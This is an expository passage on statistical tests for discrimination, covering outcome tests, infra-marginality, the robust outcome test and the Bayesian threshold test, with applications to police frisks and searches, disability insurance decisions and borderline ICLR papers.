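
### Frisks in New York

Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers may "frisk" a person they have stopped, or pat down their outer clothing, if they believe the person has a weapon. Here selection means being frisked, so a higher rate is a burden, and qualification is the probability of carrying a weapon. The police form recorded the place, the suspected crime, the person's age, sex and race, and reasons for the stop such as a "suspicious bulge" or "furtive movements".

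Officers frisked 44 percent of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57 percent of the black pedestrians and 58 percent of the Hispanic pedestrians. The researchers fitted their model of weapon possession to frisks from the first two years, then used it to estimate the risk that each person stopped in the last two years had a weapon. The table shows each group's odds of being frisked relative to the odds for white pedestrians.

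| Controls | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| Everything recorded before the frisk | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | about 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The kitchen-sink regression in the second row removes most of the disparity, largely by controlling for factors such as furtive movements, which were correlated with race and were poor predictors of a weapon. Adjusting for risk instead makes the disparity larger than it was with no controls, because the white pedestrians officers stopped were the most likely to be armed. The model estimated their average risk at 2.7 percent, compared with 1.5 percent for black pedestrians and 1.7 percent for Hispanic pedestrians.

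The researchers treat those averages as only weak support for the claim that officers also needed less evidence to stop a black pedestrian in the first place. That inference is another outcome test, so infra-marginality could make it misleading.

The disparity in frisks does not necessarily mean that officers applied a lower threshold to minorities. To check their method, the researchers simulated ten million stops in which the chance of a frisk depended on the other items in the records and never on race. The kitchen-sink regression found almost no direct effect of race, as it should. But at equal risk, the true odds of a frisk were 1.6 times as high for black pedestrians as for white ones, and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic pedestrians. The risk-adjusted regression produced estimates close to both figures.

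So officers who ignored race but relied on poor evidence could have produced much of the real disparity. The simulation may overstate how much, because a model of frisks that leaves out race will attribute some of any direct racial effect to variables correlated with race. The method establishes a burden that risk does not justify, which is closer to the legal idea of disparate impact than to a double standard.

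It is doubtful that the officers were following a threshold, because they frisked more than 40 percent of even the lowest-risk people, while the riskiest had only about a 10 percent chance of carrying a weapon. A single odds ratio can also hide a disparity that reverses with risk. Officers frisked Hispanic people more often than black people among low-risk pedestrians, but less often among high-risk pedestrians.

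### What the records leave out

Estimates for people whom officers did not frisk have the same weakness as estimates for rejected applicants. The officer may have acted on something not recorded on the form, such as an evasive answer.

To see whether such facts could explain the result, Jung and colleagues assumed a hidden trait that could as much as triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of having a weapon, and that could be as common or rare as necessary in each group. Black and Hispanic pedestrians still had higher odds of a frisk at equal risk. A test on simulated data supported the limit of three. When the researchers deleted 20 of the form's checkboxes from that data, allowing for a hidden trait of that strength was more than enough to cover the true disparities.

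In the later paper, Jung and colleagues replace the imaginary trait with a direct assumption about error. The auditor assumes that the estimates are wrong by at most some average amount, say three percentage points, and computes the largest and smallest disparities possible under that assumption. The data narrow this range, because the average true risk of the people searched must match the share of them who had a weapon. The auditor can also raise the assumed error until a disparity of zero becomes possible, then judge whether an error that large is believable.

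Private information can make the test give the wrong answer even when the estimates are right on average. The employer in the earlier example knew the schools and former employers of one group but not of the other. If the auditor's files contain none of this, everyone's estimate is 50 percent. With a single threshold of 60 percent, the employer hires the half of the first group whom it knows to have an 80 percent chance of success and nobody from the second. Among people with the same estimate, the chance of being hired is then 50 percent in the first group and zero in the second. The gap again arises because the chances of success, as the employer sees them, are spread differently in the two groups, although everyone looks identical to the auditor.

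### Asking the applicants

Both problems become easier if the auditor can learn the truth about everyone, including the people who were turned down. Low and Pistaferri (2025), in *Outcome Tests and Screening Errors*, found such a case in American disability insurance. Examiners at the Social Security Administration decide from paperwork whether an applicant is too disabled to work. Many applicants aged 50 and over had also taken part in a national health survey, which asked whether a lasting health problem kept them from working altogether. An applicant's qualification here is the probability that the answer is yes.

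Among 1,605 linked applications, 51 percent of the women and 44 percent of the men reported such a problem. Yet examiners denied 65 percent of the women's applications and 54 percent of the men's. The researchers used health, occupation and application data to estimate each applicant's probability of being disabled. Among applicants with the same estimated probability, women were about 12 percentage points more likely to be denied. The gap fell to 9 points when the researchers controlled for the benefits an applicant stood to receive, and to 8 when they also controlled for race, marital status and type of claim.

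They also calculated the thresholds. If examiners deny everyone below some probability, and they deny 65 percent of women, the women's threshold is the 65th percentile of women's probabilities. The same calculation for men gives a threshold 0.12 lower. On appeal to a second examiner, the difference was 0.05, too small to distinguish from chance in the smaller sample of appeals.

The calculation assumes that examiners ranked applicants much as the researchers' model did, and the evidence for that is not very strong. Under a strict threshold, the probability of denial would drop from 100% to zero at one point on the scale. In the data, raising the probability of being disabled from zero to 100% lowered the probability of denial by only about 22 percentage points. The examiners must have been using other information or deciding rather erratically. The two thresholds are probably better understood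 as a summary of unequal treatment than as standards any examiner applied.

Self-reports are uncertain too, because women might describe the same condition as disabling more readily than men. Low and Pistaferri found that people of both sexes who reported a severe disability also had more hospital stays, more diagnoses and higher death rates. In a companion study, they adjusted for differences in how people judge severity and got similar results. Reporting habits are therefore less likely to explain the gap, though a small difference in habits could account for part of it.

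They also make a claim that, if correct, would undermine the outcome test even without infra-marginality. In their example, men and women have identical distributions of estimated disability, and examiners require an estimate of 0.50 to approve women but only 0.41 to approve men. Yet 57 percent of the denied applicants of each sex can in fact work, so the outcome test detects no discrimination.

The estimates in the example are not accurate probabilities. Under the distributions it assumes, 58 percent of the people to whom examiners give a 10 percent chance of being disabled are disabled, compared with 45 percent of those given a 50 percent chance. With accurate estimates, the earlier result about identical distributions would apply, and the outcome test would detect the stricter threshold for women. The example therefore shows that the test can fail when decision makers' judgement is badly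 calibrated.

Collecting the truth independently is useful well beyond disability insurance. In a study published in 1969, a doctor, a psychologist, an occupational therapist, a social worker and a vocational counsellor examined 2,454 disability applicants and judged them without regard to the official decisions. An employer could similarly pay a random sample of applicants, including rejected ones, to complete a typical piece of work, and have someone grade it without knowing who did it. The grades would measure skill better than they measure reliability or teamwork, but they would give the auditor an outcome for people who never got the job.

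## Testing with group totals alone

An auditor often has only group totals, without scores or files. A police force or a company may disclose only how many people it selected from each group and how many of those selections turned out well. These totals give each group a selection rate and a success rate, but neither rate alone reveals the threshold. Some economists have argued that in policing the success rate should equal the threshold, because drivers adjust their behavior in response to the police. More recently, statisticians have shown that the two rates together can identify which group faced the higher threshold, under a condition that is often roughly true.

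### Drivers who respond to the police

The argument about drivers comes from *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (Knowles, Persico and Todd, 2001). In the paper's model, officers want to find drugs, but each search takes time and effort. If officers value that time and effort at 0.3 times the value of a conviction, they gain by searching anyone with more than a 30 percent chance of carrying drugs. Drivers consider the chance of being searched when deciding whether to carry drugs.

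Suppose that officers can recognise one type of driver by the car and the time of night, and that these drivers carry drugs 60 percent of the time. Officers search them at every opportunity, so carrying drugs is no longer worthwhile and many of these drivers give it up. Drivers of another type carry drugs 10 percent of the time. Officers ignore them, so carrying drugs is almost risk-free and more of these drivers start. The adjustment stops only when both types carry drugs exactly 30 percent of the time and officers no longer care which type they search.

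Officers may still search one type more often. If a driver gains u by carrying drugs undetected, loses j when caught, and faces a probability γ of a search, carrying just breaks even when

(1 − γ)u − γj = 0, or γ = u / (u + j)

Drivers who gain $200 if they carry drugs and aren't searched, but lose $800 if they are, are indifferent between carrying and not carrying when the chance of a search is 20 percent. For drivers who stand to gain $100 or lose $900, that chance is 10 percent. Officers search the first type twice as often, but find drugs in 30 percent of searches of either type.

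In this equilibrium, every driver whom officers search is marginal. The mean excess is therefore zero, and a group's hit rate equals its threshold regardless of its mix of drivers. The auditor needs to know only the race of each driver searched and whether the officer found drugs. Prejudice appears in the model as a lower perceived cost of searching one group. If officers act as though searching a black driver costs only 0.2, the hit rate for black drivers falls to 20 percent.

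The test detects only taste-based discrimination. In the model, unprejudiced officers search black drivers more often than white drivers with the same visible characteristics if the black drivers gain more from carrying drugs or lose less when caught. Knowles and colleagues call this statistical discrimination and accept that it may be unfair to innocent drivers, who face different chances of a search because of their race.

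### Searches on Interstate 95

The Maryland State Police had to record their searches under the settlement of a racial-profiling lawsuit that the American Civil Liberties Union filed in 1993. Knowles and colleagues analysed 1,590 searches on Interstate 95 between January 1995 and January 1999. Black drivers accounted for 63 percent of the searches, although an earlier study had found that 18 percent of motorists on the road were black.

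Knowles and colleagues reported that officers found drugs in 34 percent of searches of black drivers, 32 percent of searches of white drivers and 11 percent of searches of Hispanic drivers. Chance could easily explain the difference between black and white drivers, so the researchers found no evidence of prejudice against black drivers. The low rate for Hispanic drivers did suggest prejudice against them, but it came from only 97 searches.

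The ACLU's lawyers had already used similar figures to argue the opposite. They told the court that the police found contraband on black and white motorists at almost equal rates, 28.4 and 28.8 percent, so concentrating on black motorists was unnecessary. Knowles and colleagues found this ironic, since their model predicts equal rates for unprejudiced police. But the lawyers had a point about the burden on black motorists, which the model may explain but does not reduce. In the Interstate 95 data, officers searched roughly 660 black drivers and 315 white drivers who had no drugs.

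The result also depends on what counts as a success. Knowles and colleagues noted in 2001 that if the police care only about large amounts of drugs, the same analysis would suggest bias against white drivers.

### Where the equilibrium breaks down

The model assumes that the police can search often enough to deter people. Suppose officers encounter only one in ten drivers of the type who gain $200 or lose $800. Even if officers search every one they see, the chance of a search is only 10 percent, half of what is needed to deter these drivers, so all of them carry drugs. Their hit rate is then far above the threshold, and infra-marginality returns. Dharmapala and Ross (2003), in a reply also titled *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, extended the model to allow for offenders the police do not observe and for offences of differing severity. They found that the Maryland data could then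 be consistent with prejudice against black men, no prejudice or reverse discrimination, depending on the equilibrium.

The model also assumes that the cost of a search depends only on the driver's race. In the lecture slides *Outcome Tests*, Canay calls this the model's fundamental assumption and cites work by Brock and colleagues showing that the test is unreliable without it. Suppose a search costs 0.2 in the city and 0.4 in the country for any driver, and every driver searched is marginal in that location. If 80 percent of searches of black drivers and 20 percent of searches of white drivers take place in the city, the hit rates will be 24 percent for black drivers and 36 percent for white drivers. The rates differ even though officers have shown no racial preference, because the averages combine the two thresholds in different proportions.

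Location made a large difference in Maryland. The settlement covered every search by the state police, and only about a third of those searches were on Interstate 95. In *Reconsidering Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, Sanga (2009) reproduced the original result and then added searches from the other roads and later years.

| Searches | White hit rate | Black hit rate | Hispanic hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
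| Interstate 95, 1995–99 | 32.6% | 34.9% | 12.4% |
| All Maryland, 1995–99 | 35.2% | 29.4% | 10.2% |
| Interstate 95, 1995–2006 | 27.7% | 26.1% | 7.7% |
| Other roads, 1995–2006 | 40.8% | 29.3% | 9.5% |

The model implies substantial prejudice against black drivers on the other roads. Sanga suggests that the police may have changed their behaviour on Interstate 95 because the lawsuit was about that road. But the table is also evidence against the model, because a single cost of searching white drivers cannot explain their hit rates of 27.7 percent on Interstate 95 and 40.8 percent elsewhere. Sanga notes that officers may have valued finds on Interstate 95 more highly because they were larger.

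Among searches with a known location, comparing drivers in the same neighbourhood reduced the gap between white and black drivers from 9.8 to 7.7 points, and between white and Hispanic drivers from 29.3 to 25.5. Differences in search costs may therefore explain part of the gap. But the smaller gaps could understate the bias, because police managers might have ordered too many searches in minority neighbourhoods out of prejudice.

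Persico and Todd later showed in *Using Hit Rate Tests to Test for Racial Bias in Law Enforcement* that the test can still work when officers differ in their prejudices and search costs. This helps when one officer is more zealous than another, but not necessarily when the same officer's search costs vary from driver to driver.

The model also implies that everyone officers search is equally likely to be carrying contraband, so nothing the officers could see beforehand should predict who is. Researchers with detailed records can check this, and New York's records of pedestrian frisks contradict it. Gaebler and Goel, in *Supporting Information for A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, trained a statistical model on what officers had recorded before each frisk. Given one person with a weapon and one without, it assigned the higher risk to the armed person 79 percent of the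 time.

The equilibrium is even less plausible in hiring. Well-qualified applicants would have to let their skills decline until they were barely worth employing, because they expected to get the job. Anyone auditing an employer therefore needs a test that allows for infra-marginal hires.

### Requiring two signs at once

Gaebler and Goel offer such a test, the *robust outcome test*. The auditor infers that a group faced a higher threshold only if it has both a lower selection rate and a higher success rate than the other group. If one group is higher on both rates, the auditor draws no conclusion. The calculation needs four numbers and no information about individual candidates. The auditor doesn't adjust for anything, so they don't need to know what the employer noticed about each applicant.

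In the earlier lending example, borrowers from two groups face the same threshold but repay 71 and 64 percent of the time. The lender also approves a larger share of the group that repays more often, so an auditor using the robust test correctly withholds a verdict.

The hypothetical employer with 100 applicants from each of groups A and B illustrates the other possibilities. It keeps its threshold for A at 0.6, so it hires 60 percent of A, and 70 percent of those hires succeed. The table shows the results for different B thresholds.

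| Threshold for B | B's selection rate | B's success rate | What the auditor infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10% | 80% | B faced a higher threshold |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67% | No verdict |
| 0.4 | 60% | 53% | No verdict |
| 0.2 | 100% | 40% | A faced a higher threshold |

The auditor never makes a false accusation against the employer, but misses a real double standard against A at a threshold of 0.4 because the selection rates are equal. When the auditor withholds a verdict, the thresholds may therefore still differ.

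### The theorem and its proof

The test depends on a condition called the *monotone likelihood ratio property*. Imagine sorting all the applicants by qualification and noting what share of them belongs to group B at each level. The condition holds if this share only rises, or only falls, from the bottom of the scale to the top. In symbols, if f_A(q) and f_B(q) are the densities of qualification in the two groups, the ratio

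f_B(q) / f_A(q)

must never switch between rising and falling as q increases. For the hypothetical employer, the ratios from the lowest score to the highest are 40/20, 30/20, 20/30 and 10/30. They only fall, so the condition holds.

Now suppose the condition holds, both groups have candidates throughout the range from 0 to 1, and the employer selects some candidates from each group using thresholds t_A and t_B. The theorem says that if

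P(Q ≥ t_B | B) < P(Q ≥ t_A | A)

and

E[Q | Q ≥ t_B, B] > E[Q | Q ≥ t_A, A]

then t_B > t_A. The first line says that B has the lower selection rate, and the second that B has the higher success rate.

The proof uses the fact that the condition makes one group stronger at every point that matters. At any threshold applied to both groups, the stronger group's selection and success rates would both be at least as high as the weaker group's. We then assume that B's threshold is no higher than A's. There are two cases.

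If B is the stronger group, its selection rate at A's threshold would be at least as high as A's. Lowering the threshold for B cannot reduce that rate, so B cannot have the lower selection rate.

If B is the weaker group, its success rate at A's threshold would be no higher than A's. Lowering B's threshold can only add people weaker than those already selected, which cannot raise B's success rate, so it would still be no higher than A's.

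In both cases, at least one of the two signs is missing. If both are present, B's threshold must be higher than A's. The auditor can't tell from the totals which group is stronger, but doesn't need to know this to use the test.

Gaebler and Goel also prove a more general version that does not require a sharp threshold. The chance of selection can rise gradually with qualification, for example as

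P(selected | q) = 1 / (1 + exp(λ(t − q)))

where a larger λ means that the decision maker responds more sharply to qualification. The result holds if λ is the same for both groups. An employer who judges one group carefully and the other erratically may not satisfy this.

With real data, a difference in selection rates or success rates could be due to chance. Suppose an employer hires 200 of 1,000 women and 200 of 800 men, and 150 of the women and 130 of the men succeed. Women have a lower selection rate than men (20 percent against 25 percent) and a higher success rate (75 percent against 65 percent). One-sided tests give p-values of about 0.006 for selection and 0.014 for success. The auditor should report the larger, 0.014, because the conclusion requires both differences to be real. The difference in success rates will often be harder to establish because success can be measured only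 among the people hired.

### How the test can mislead

The monotone likelihood ratio property can fail when one group's qualifications are more spread out than the other's. For normal distributions, it holds only if the standard deviations are equal, so it fails in the earlier comparison between a baseline group (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and a more varied one (mean −0.5, standard deviation 1.5). With a threshold of 0 for both, the employer hires 37 percent of the more varied group and 50 percent of the baseline group. The average qualification among hires is 1.03 in the more varied group and 0.80 in the baseline group, so the auditor would wrongly infer a double standard.

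The condition fails here because the more varied group is over-represented among both the weakest applicants, who lower its selection rate, and the strongest, who raise its average. The difference in spread need not be large. With a mean of −0.5, a standard deviation just over 1.2 is enough for the same error.

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so researchers often model them with *beta distributions*, which have two parameters, α and β. Gaebler and Goel state that the condition holds for two beta distributions with the same total, α + β. Their 2024 draft instead required equal variances, which is not sufficient. For example, a distribution with α = 2 and β = 2 and one with α = 1.76 and β = 0.44 both have a variance of 0.05, with means of 0.5 and 0.8. The second has relatively more people near both 0 and 1, so the ratio of its density to the first's falls and then rises.

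Equal totals mean roughly that the decision maker finds it equally hard to tell strong candidates from weak ones in both groups, which may not be true of an employer. The earlier employer had useful information about only one group. It hired half of that group, and 80 percent of those hires succeeded. It hired everyone in the other group, and 50 percent succeeded. An auditor using the robust test would conclude that the employer had discriminated against the group it knew better, although both groups faced the same threshold.

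Gaebler and Goel published a similar counterexample. A lender requires every applicant to have at least a 50 percent chance of repaying. It approves 50 percent of one group and 38 percent of another. Approved borrowers repay 62 percent of the time in the first group and 67 percent in the second. An auditor with only these totals could not distinguish this lender from one that held the second group to a higher standard.

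### Checks in four settings

To find out how often the condition holds, Gaebler and Goel estimated risk distributions for Black, Hispanic and white people in four datasets. The datasets covered applicants to an online lender, defendants with COMPAS scores, pedestrians stopped by the New York police, and law students who would later take the bar exam. For each dataset, they divided people into ten levels of risk and plotted each group's share at every level. The shares mostly rose or fell steadily as risk increased.

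This evidence is encouraging but indirect. The condition concerns the probabilities that lenders or officers had in mind, while the researchers estimated probabilities from the available records. If a loan officer knew more about white applicants than the records contained, the estimates would not show it. None of the four settings was hiring, where employers may know much more about some applicants' backgrounds than others'.

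The researchers then tested whether the departures mattered. They used the estimated distributions to simulate decisions with every combination of thresholds, so they knew which group had faced the higher one. The robust test was almost always correct when it produced a conclusive result, and it was almost always inconclusive when the thresholds were equal. The ordinary outcome test often indicated discrimination where there was none, and often indicated it against the group that the simulated decision maker had favoured.

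The robust test gave the fewest verdicts in the law-school data, where the groups differed most in their chances of passing the exam. A group with a much higher overall success rate tends to have both a higher selection rate and a higher success rate among those selected, even if it faces a somewhat higher threshold, and only a large double standard changes that pattern. An auditor comparing groups with very different qualifications may therefore learn nothing from the test about small or moderate discrimination.

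### Police searches in California

Because a search is a burden, the auditor looks for a group with a higher search rate and a lower hit rate, the reverse of the pattern for a benefit. The same theorem covers both cases. If officers search Black drivers more often than white drivers and find contraband in a smaller share of those searches, then white drivers have the lower selection rate and the higher success rate. White drivers must therefore have faced the higher threshold, so officers searched Black drivers on weaker evidence.

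Gaebler and Goel applied the test to 2.8 million stops that California police made in 2022. They included the 56 agencies that had each stopped at least 1,000 Black, 1,000 Hispanic and 1,000 white people. The test indicated discrimination against Black people at 33 agencies and against Hispanic people at 32. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive.

Chance is a poor explanation for this pattern. If the groups had identical risk distributions and faced identical thresholds, random variation would put about a quarter of the agencies in each of the four combinations of higher and lower rates. It would produce about 14 findings of discrimination against Black people and 14 against white people, rather than the observed 33 and almost none.

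The ordinary outcome test gave different results. At about a third of the agencies, searches of Black people found contraband more often than searches of white people, which would suggest discrimination against white people. Gaebler and Goel consider this implausible given earlier research and count it against the ordinary test. That argument is rather weak, because giving the expected answer should not make a test more credible. Their simulations are better evidence because the true thresholds were known.

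The California records were too incomplete for the researchers to check the monotone likelihood ratio property directly, so they relied on the finding that it approximately held in New York. They also examined only the decision to search someone after a stop, so the test does not account for whether officers stopped Black drivers on weaker grounds.

An agency-wide result also doesn't identify who applied the double standard. Officers might search on weaker evidence in neighbourhoods with many minority residents, while treating everyone within a neighbourhood alike. Gaebler and Goel point out that comparing people only within neighbourhoods would hide this pattern. A police chief would need to know about the pattern, because retraining individual officers would not help if the cause was a policy on where to search.

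### Borderline papers at a machine-learning conference

*Bias at the Borderline* adapts the robust test to a setting with much more information. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews of both rejected and accepted papers. Reviewers score each submission, and an organiser, the area chair, decides when the scores leave the outcome open. The audit covered 31,711 submissions from 2019 to 2025 and focused on 10,416 borderline ones, whose average scores were within half a standard deviation of the score that gave a paper an even chance of acceptance. Many of these were still not close calls, since the acceptance rate rose from about 12 percent for the lowest scores in this range to 86 percent for the highest.

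The audit tested whether area chairs demanded more of three kinds of paper: those with no author from a top-25 computer-science institution, those from outside a list of rich Western democracies, and those with at least one author whose name suggested a woman. Only the first kind had a consistently lower acceptance rate at the same reviewer scores. The gap was 0.5 percentage points in one half of the papers and 1.6 in the other. Reviewers' scores differed little by institutional prestige, so the gap seems to come from the area chairs' decisions.

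The gap was small enough that it might have arisen by chance. When the researchers randomly shuffled the prestige labels within each year, 27 percent of the shuffles produced a gap at least as large as the one in the combined data. They then examined 5,486 borderline papers from 2026, which they collected only after registering their plan. The gap in those papers was 2.8 points, and only about 3 percent of shuffles produced one at least as large.

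To test whether a higher bar explained the gap, the audit compared what happened to papers after the decision. For accepted papers, it measured citations, how far later work cited the paper in place of earlier work, and two kinds of novelty. For rejected papers, it used the same four measures plus the standing of the venue, if any, that eventually published them. This gave nine comparisons for each of three groups, or 27 outcome tests in total.

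Rejected papers can also provide evidence of a higher bar. If area chairs demand more of a group, they will reject some of its better papers, so its rejected papers should do better later. The audit treats this pattern as supporting evidence because the published theorem covers only selected candidates. But the same two-case proof works for rejected candidates. If B's threshold is no higher than A's, then either B is the stronger group and its rejection rate is no higher than A's, or B is the weaker group and its rejected candidates do no better than A's.

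The full guarantee does not apply to the audit, however, because the audit adjusted acceptance rates for reviewers' scores and used citations and similar measures as proxies for the quality that area chairs were judging. It could also trace only about 70 percent of the rejected papers.

None of the 27 tests gave reliable evidence that a group with a lower acceptance rate also faced a higher bar, and ten had no usable margin of error. Papers without an author from a top-25 institution had lower citation rankings than other papers with the same scores, whether area chairs had accepted or rejected them. Accepted papers from outside the Western democracies had higher citation rankings, which would count as a sign of discrimination under the ordinary outcome test. But papers from these countries also had a slightly higher acceptance rate at equal scores, so the robust test was inconclusive. Results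 for women were also inconclusive, partly because the acceptance gap changed direction between the two halves of the data.

### Why the null result does not exonerate

A paper from a famous laboratory gets more attention, so it may attract more citations than an equally good paper from elsewhere. The audit adjusted for how often others had cited the authors' earlier work, but this probably could not remove every advantage of being well known. Any remaining advantage would make papers from less prestigious institutions look worse than they are, and could hide the fact that those papers were held to a higher standard.

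A double standard of the size that the acceptance gap implies would be easily hidden. The acceptance rate rises by 74 points across the borderline range, which is one standard deviation wide, so a gap of 1.6 points corresponds to needing a score only about 0.02 standard deviations higher. In the audit's simulations, the smallest difference it could reliably detect in the outcomes of accepted papers was about 0.15 standard deviations. The audit calls its null result informative, which is fair for a large double standard but less so for a small one.

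Preprints provide another clue that area chairs may have used prestige as evidence. ICLR's reviewing is double-blind, so submissions omit authors' names, but authors may post a public preprint before the decision. At equal scores, papers without an author from a top-25 institution had an acceptance rate 3.4 points lower than other papers among those with such a preprint, but only 0.2 points lower among those without a preprint.

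An area chair who recognises a paper from a famous laboratory may rate its chances higher. If that adjustment is accurate, an outcome test should not flag it, just as it would not flag an employer who accurately used group membership as evidence. But double-blind review is meant to prevent such statistical discrimination even when it is accurate.

The preprint pattern does not prove that this happened. Authors who post preprints may differ from those who don't in seniority, field or confidence, and nobody knows which preprints the area chairs had seen. The comparison was also not among the audit's main registered tests. A better test would change what area chairs can find out, for example by requiring preprints to remain anonymous until the decision, and check whether the gap disappears.

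## Estimating hidden thresholds with a statistical model

Two police forces can have identical records while applying opposite double standards. Simoiu and colleagues constructed a hypothetical pair, each with a red group and a blue group of drivers. In both places, officers search 71 percent of the red drivers they stop and 64 percent of the blue drivers, and they find contraband in 39 percent of searches of red drivers and 44 percent of searches of blue drivers. The next table adds information that an auditor could not see.

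| | Red drivers, both places | Blue drivers, first place | Blue drivers, second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a search | 30% | 35% | 25% |
| Average chance of carrying contraband | 35% | 39% | 34% |
| Standard deviation of that chance | 9 points | 9 points | 18 points |
| Search rate | 71% | 64% | 64% |
| Hit rate | 39% | 44% | 44% |

Officers search red drivers on weaker evidence than blue drivers in the first of the two places, but do the opposite in the second. Blue drivers in the second place vary twice as much, however, so the ones officers search clear the threshold by 19 points on average instead of 9, which more than offsets the lower threshold. Both simple tests therefore suggest discrimination against red drivers in both places. The robust outcome test does too, and it is wrong about the second place because the distributions there violate its condition.

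Two observed rates per group are not enough to determine the group's threshold. Even if the auditor assumes that each distribution has a simple shape, described by its average and spread, the threshold is a third unknown. Simoiu and colleagues designed the *threshold test* to estimate all three together. It combines totals from many police departments and adds assumptions about how the departments resemble each other.

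### One traffic stop, in three steps

The test starts from a model of what happens when an officer from a particular department stops a driver of a particular race.

1. The officer takes in everything visible, such as the driver's age, record and nervousness, and arrives at a probability p that the driver has contraband. The model treats p as a random draw from a beta distribution with mean φ and total λ. (The total is the sum α + β from the previous section, and a larger total means a narrower distribution.)
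2. The officer searches the driver if p is at least t, the department's threshold for that race.
3. If the officer searches, the chance of finding contraband is p.

The auditor needs only the numbers of stops, searches and finds for each race in each department. As with the outcome test, the auditor does not need to know what the officer noticed.

Any guess at φ, λ and t implies a search rate and a hit rate, so the auditor can calculate how likely the observed counts would be if the guess were right. The test is *Bayesian*, meaning it starts with a *prior*, a statement of which values are plausible before anyone looks at the data, and then gives more weight to the values that fit the counts better. It produces an estimate of each threshold and a *credible interval*, a range that contains the threshold with, say, 95 percent probability if the model and the prior are right.

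### More unknowns than observations

With 100 departments and four racial groups, there are 400 combinations of department and group. The auditor observes a search rate and a hit rate for each, which gives 800 rates. But each combination has its own φ, λ and t, which makes 1,200 unknowns.

Simoiu and colleagues reduce the number by assuming that race and department contribute separately to each distribution:

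log-odds of φ = race term + department term

log of λ = race term + department term

Suppose 10 percent of the white drivers and 15 percent of the black drivers whom one department stops have contraband. The odds are then about 1.6 times as high for black drivers, and the model requires the same ratio everywhere. In a department where the figure for white drivers is 20 percent, it must be 28 percent for black drivers. The thresholds remain free to vary. For D departments and R groups, the number of unknowns falls from 3DR to

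DR + 2(D + R − 1)

which is 606 in this case, comfortably below 800.

Simoiu and colleagues note that there are fewer unknowns than observations when there are at least three groups and five departments. With two groups and D departments, the formula gives 4D + 2 unknowns and 4D observations, so an auditor comparing only men and women always has two observations too few, however many departments there are. Even with enough observations, the estimates may be imprecise, because quite different combinations of values may fit the data almost equally well.

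The rest of the information comes from the priors. Most are loose, and allow anything from 2 to 98 percent of a group to be carrying contraband. The prior on thresholds affects the estimates more, because it treats a group's thresholds in different departments as draws from one statewide distribution. If a department has stopped only 40 Asian drivers, its estimated threshold for them will be close to the state average for Asian drivers. This prevents extreme estimates based on few stops, but it also makes a small department with an unusual policy look ordinary.

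### North Carolina

North Carolina's police recorded 9.5 million traffic stops between 2009 and 2014. Simoiu and colleagues excluded the state patrol, which made 47 percent of the stops but only 12 percent of the searches, and kept the 4.5 million stops made by the 100 largest local departments.

| Drivers | Stops | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
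| White | 2,227,214 | 3.1% | 32% | 15% | 14–16% |
| Black | 1,810,608 | 5.4% | 29% | 7% | 3–10% |
| Hispanic | 384,186 | 4.1% | 19% | 6% | 5–8% |
| Asian | 67,508 | 1.7% | 26% | 13% | 11–16% |

The hit rate for black drivers was only three percentage points below the rate for white drivers, but their estimated threshold was less than half as high. For Asian drivers, the outcome test suggests discrimination but the threshold test does not, because the interval for their estimated threshold overlaps with the one for white drivers.

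The simple tests both suggested discrimination against black drivers in 57 departments, but gave opposite results in 42. The estimated threshold was lower for black drivers than for white drivers in nearly all of them.

Raleigh, the state's second-largest department by number of stops, was one of the departments where the two tests disagreed. Its officers searched 4 percent of black drivers and 2 percent of white drivers, and found contraband in 16 percent of the searches of black drivers and 13 percent of the searches of white drivers. Under the outcome test, the lower hit rate for white drivers indicates discrimination against them. The threshold test indicates discrimination against black drivers, because it estimates that officers searched black drivers when the chance of finding contraband was above 6 percent, but white drivers only when it was above 9 percent. In the fitted model, the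 share of drivers with more than a 20 percent chance of carrying contraband is about four times as large among black drivers as among white drivers, and searches of these drivers raise the hit rate for black drivers.

Simoiu and colleagues give three reasons to believe the threshold test here. First, all the tests indicate that Raleigh's officers discriminated against Hispanic drivers, so the outcome test's result for black drivers differs from the pattern. But officers could treat the two groups differently. Second, earlier research makes bias against white drivers unlikely, but this argument is as weak here as it was for the California searches. The third reason is much better because it uses information that the model did not. Stops of black drivers in Raleigh were three times as likely to lead to a search prompted by the officer seeing suspected contraband. Such searches find contraband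 52 percent of the time, so they could easily produce the excess of obvious cases that the model inferred.

### What the model checks can show

The fitted model reproduced the departments' search rates to within about 0.1 percentage points and their hit rates to within about 3 points. The model is therefore not badly wrong about the totals, but its thresholds could still be wrong. In the example of the red and blue drivers, two opposite sets of thresholds fit the same totals perfectly.

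Simoiu and colleagues also replaced race with the day of the week, and then with the season, to see whether the test would find "discrimination" where there should be none. The thresholds hardly differed, which is reassuring about random error. But infra-marginality causes trouble only when the distributions of risk differ, and drivers stopped on a Tuesday probably have much the same distribution as those stopped on a Thursday.

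Real officers do not apply one exact threshold, so another check added random variation to the thresholds in simulated data, and the gap between groups remained. When Pierson and colleagues repeated this check on New York data, the estimated thresholds fell steadily as the variation increased, but the racial gap remained. Both checks used the same amount of variation for every group. If officers judged black drivers less consistently than white drivers, the test could estimate a lower threshold for black drivers even if the typical threshold was the same for both groups.

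A threshold may also differ for a legitimate reason that is correlated with race. For instance, officers might search more readily at night and stop more black drivers then. Simoiu and colleagues therefore ran the test separately by year, time of day, age and sex, and found lower thresholds for black and Hispanic drivers every time. They could not do the same for the suspected offence, because the records omit it. If officers search more readily for cocaine than for marijuana, and suspect cocaine more often in black drivers, the test could wrongly indicate a double standard.

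The law requires less evidence for some searches, such as those of people on probation. When Simoiu and colleagues restricted the analysis to searches based on probable cause, a stricter legal standard, the estimated threshold rose from 15 to 40 percent for white drivers, from 13 to 38 for Asian drivers and from 6 to 21 for Hispanic drivers. For black drivers it rose only from 7 to 8. Black and Hispanic drivers still had lower thresholds than white drivers, but the gap between white and black drivers grew from 8 percentage points to 32. Either officers barely applied the stricter standard to black drivers, or the test is much better at showing which threshold is lower than at measuring the gap.

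### A faster version

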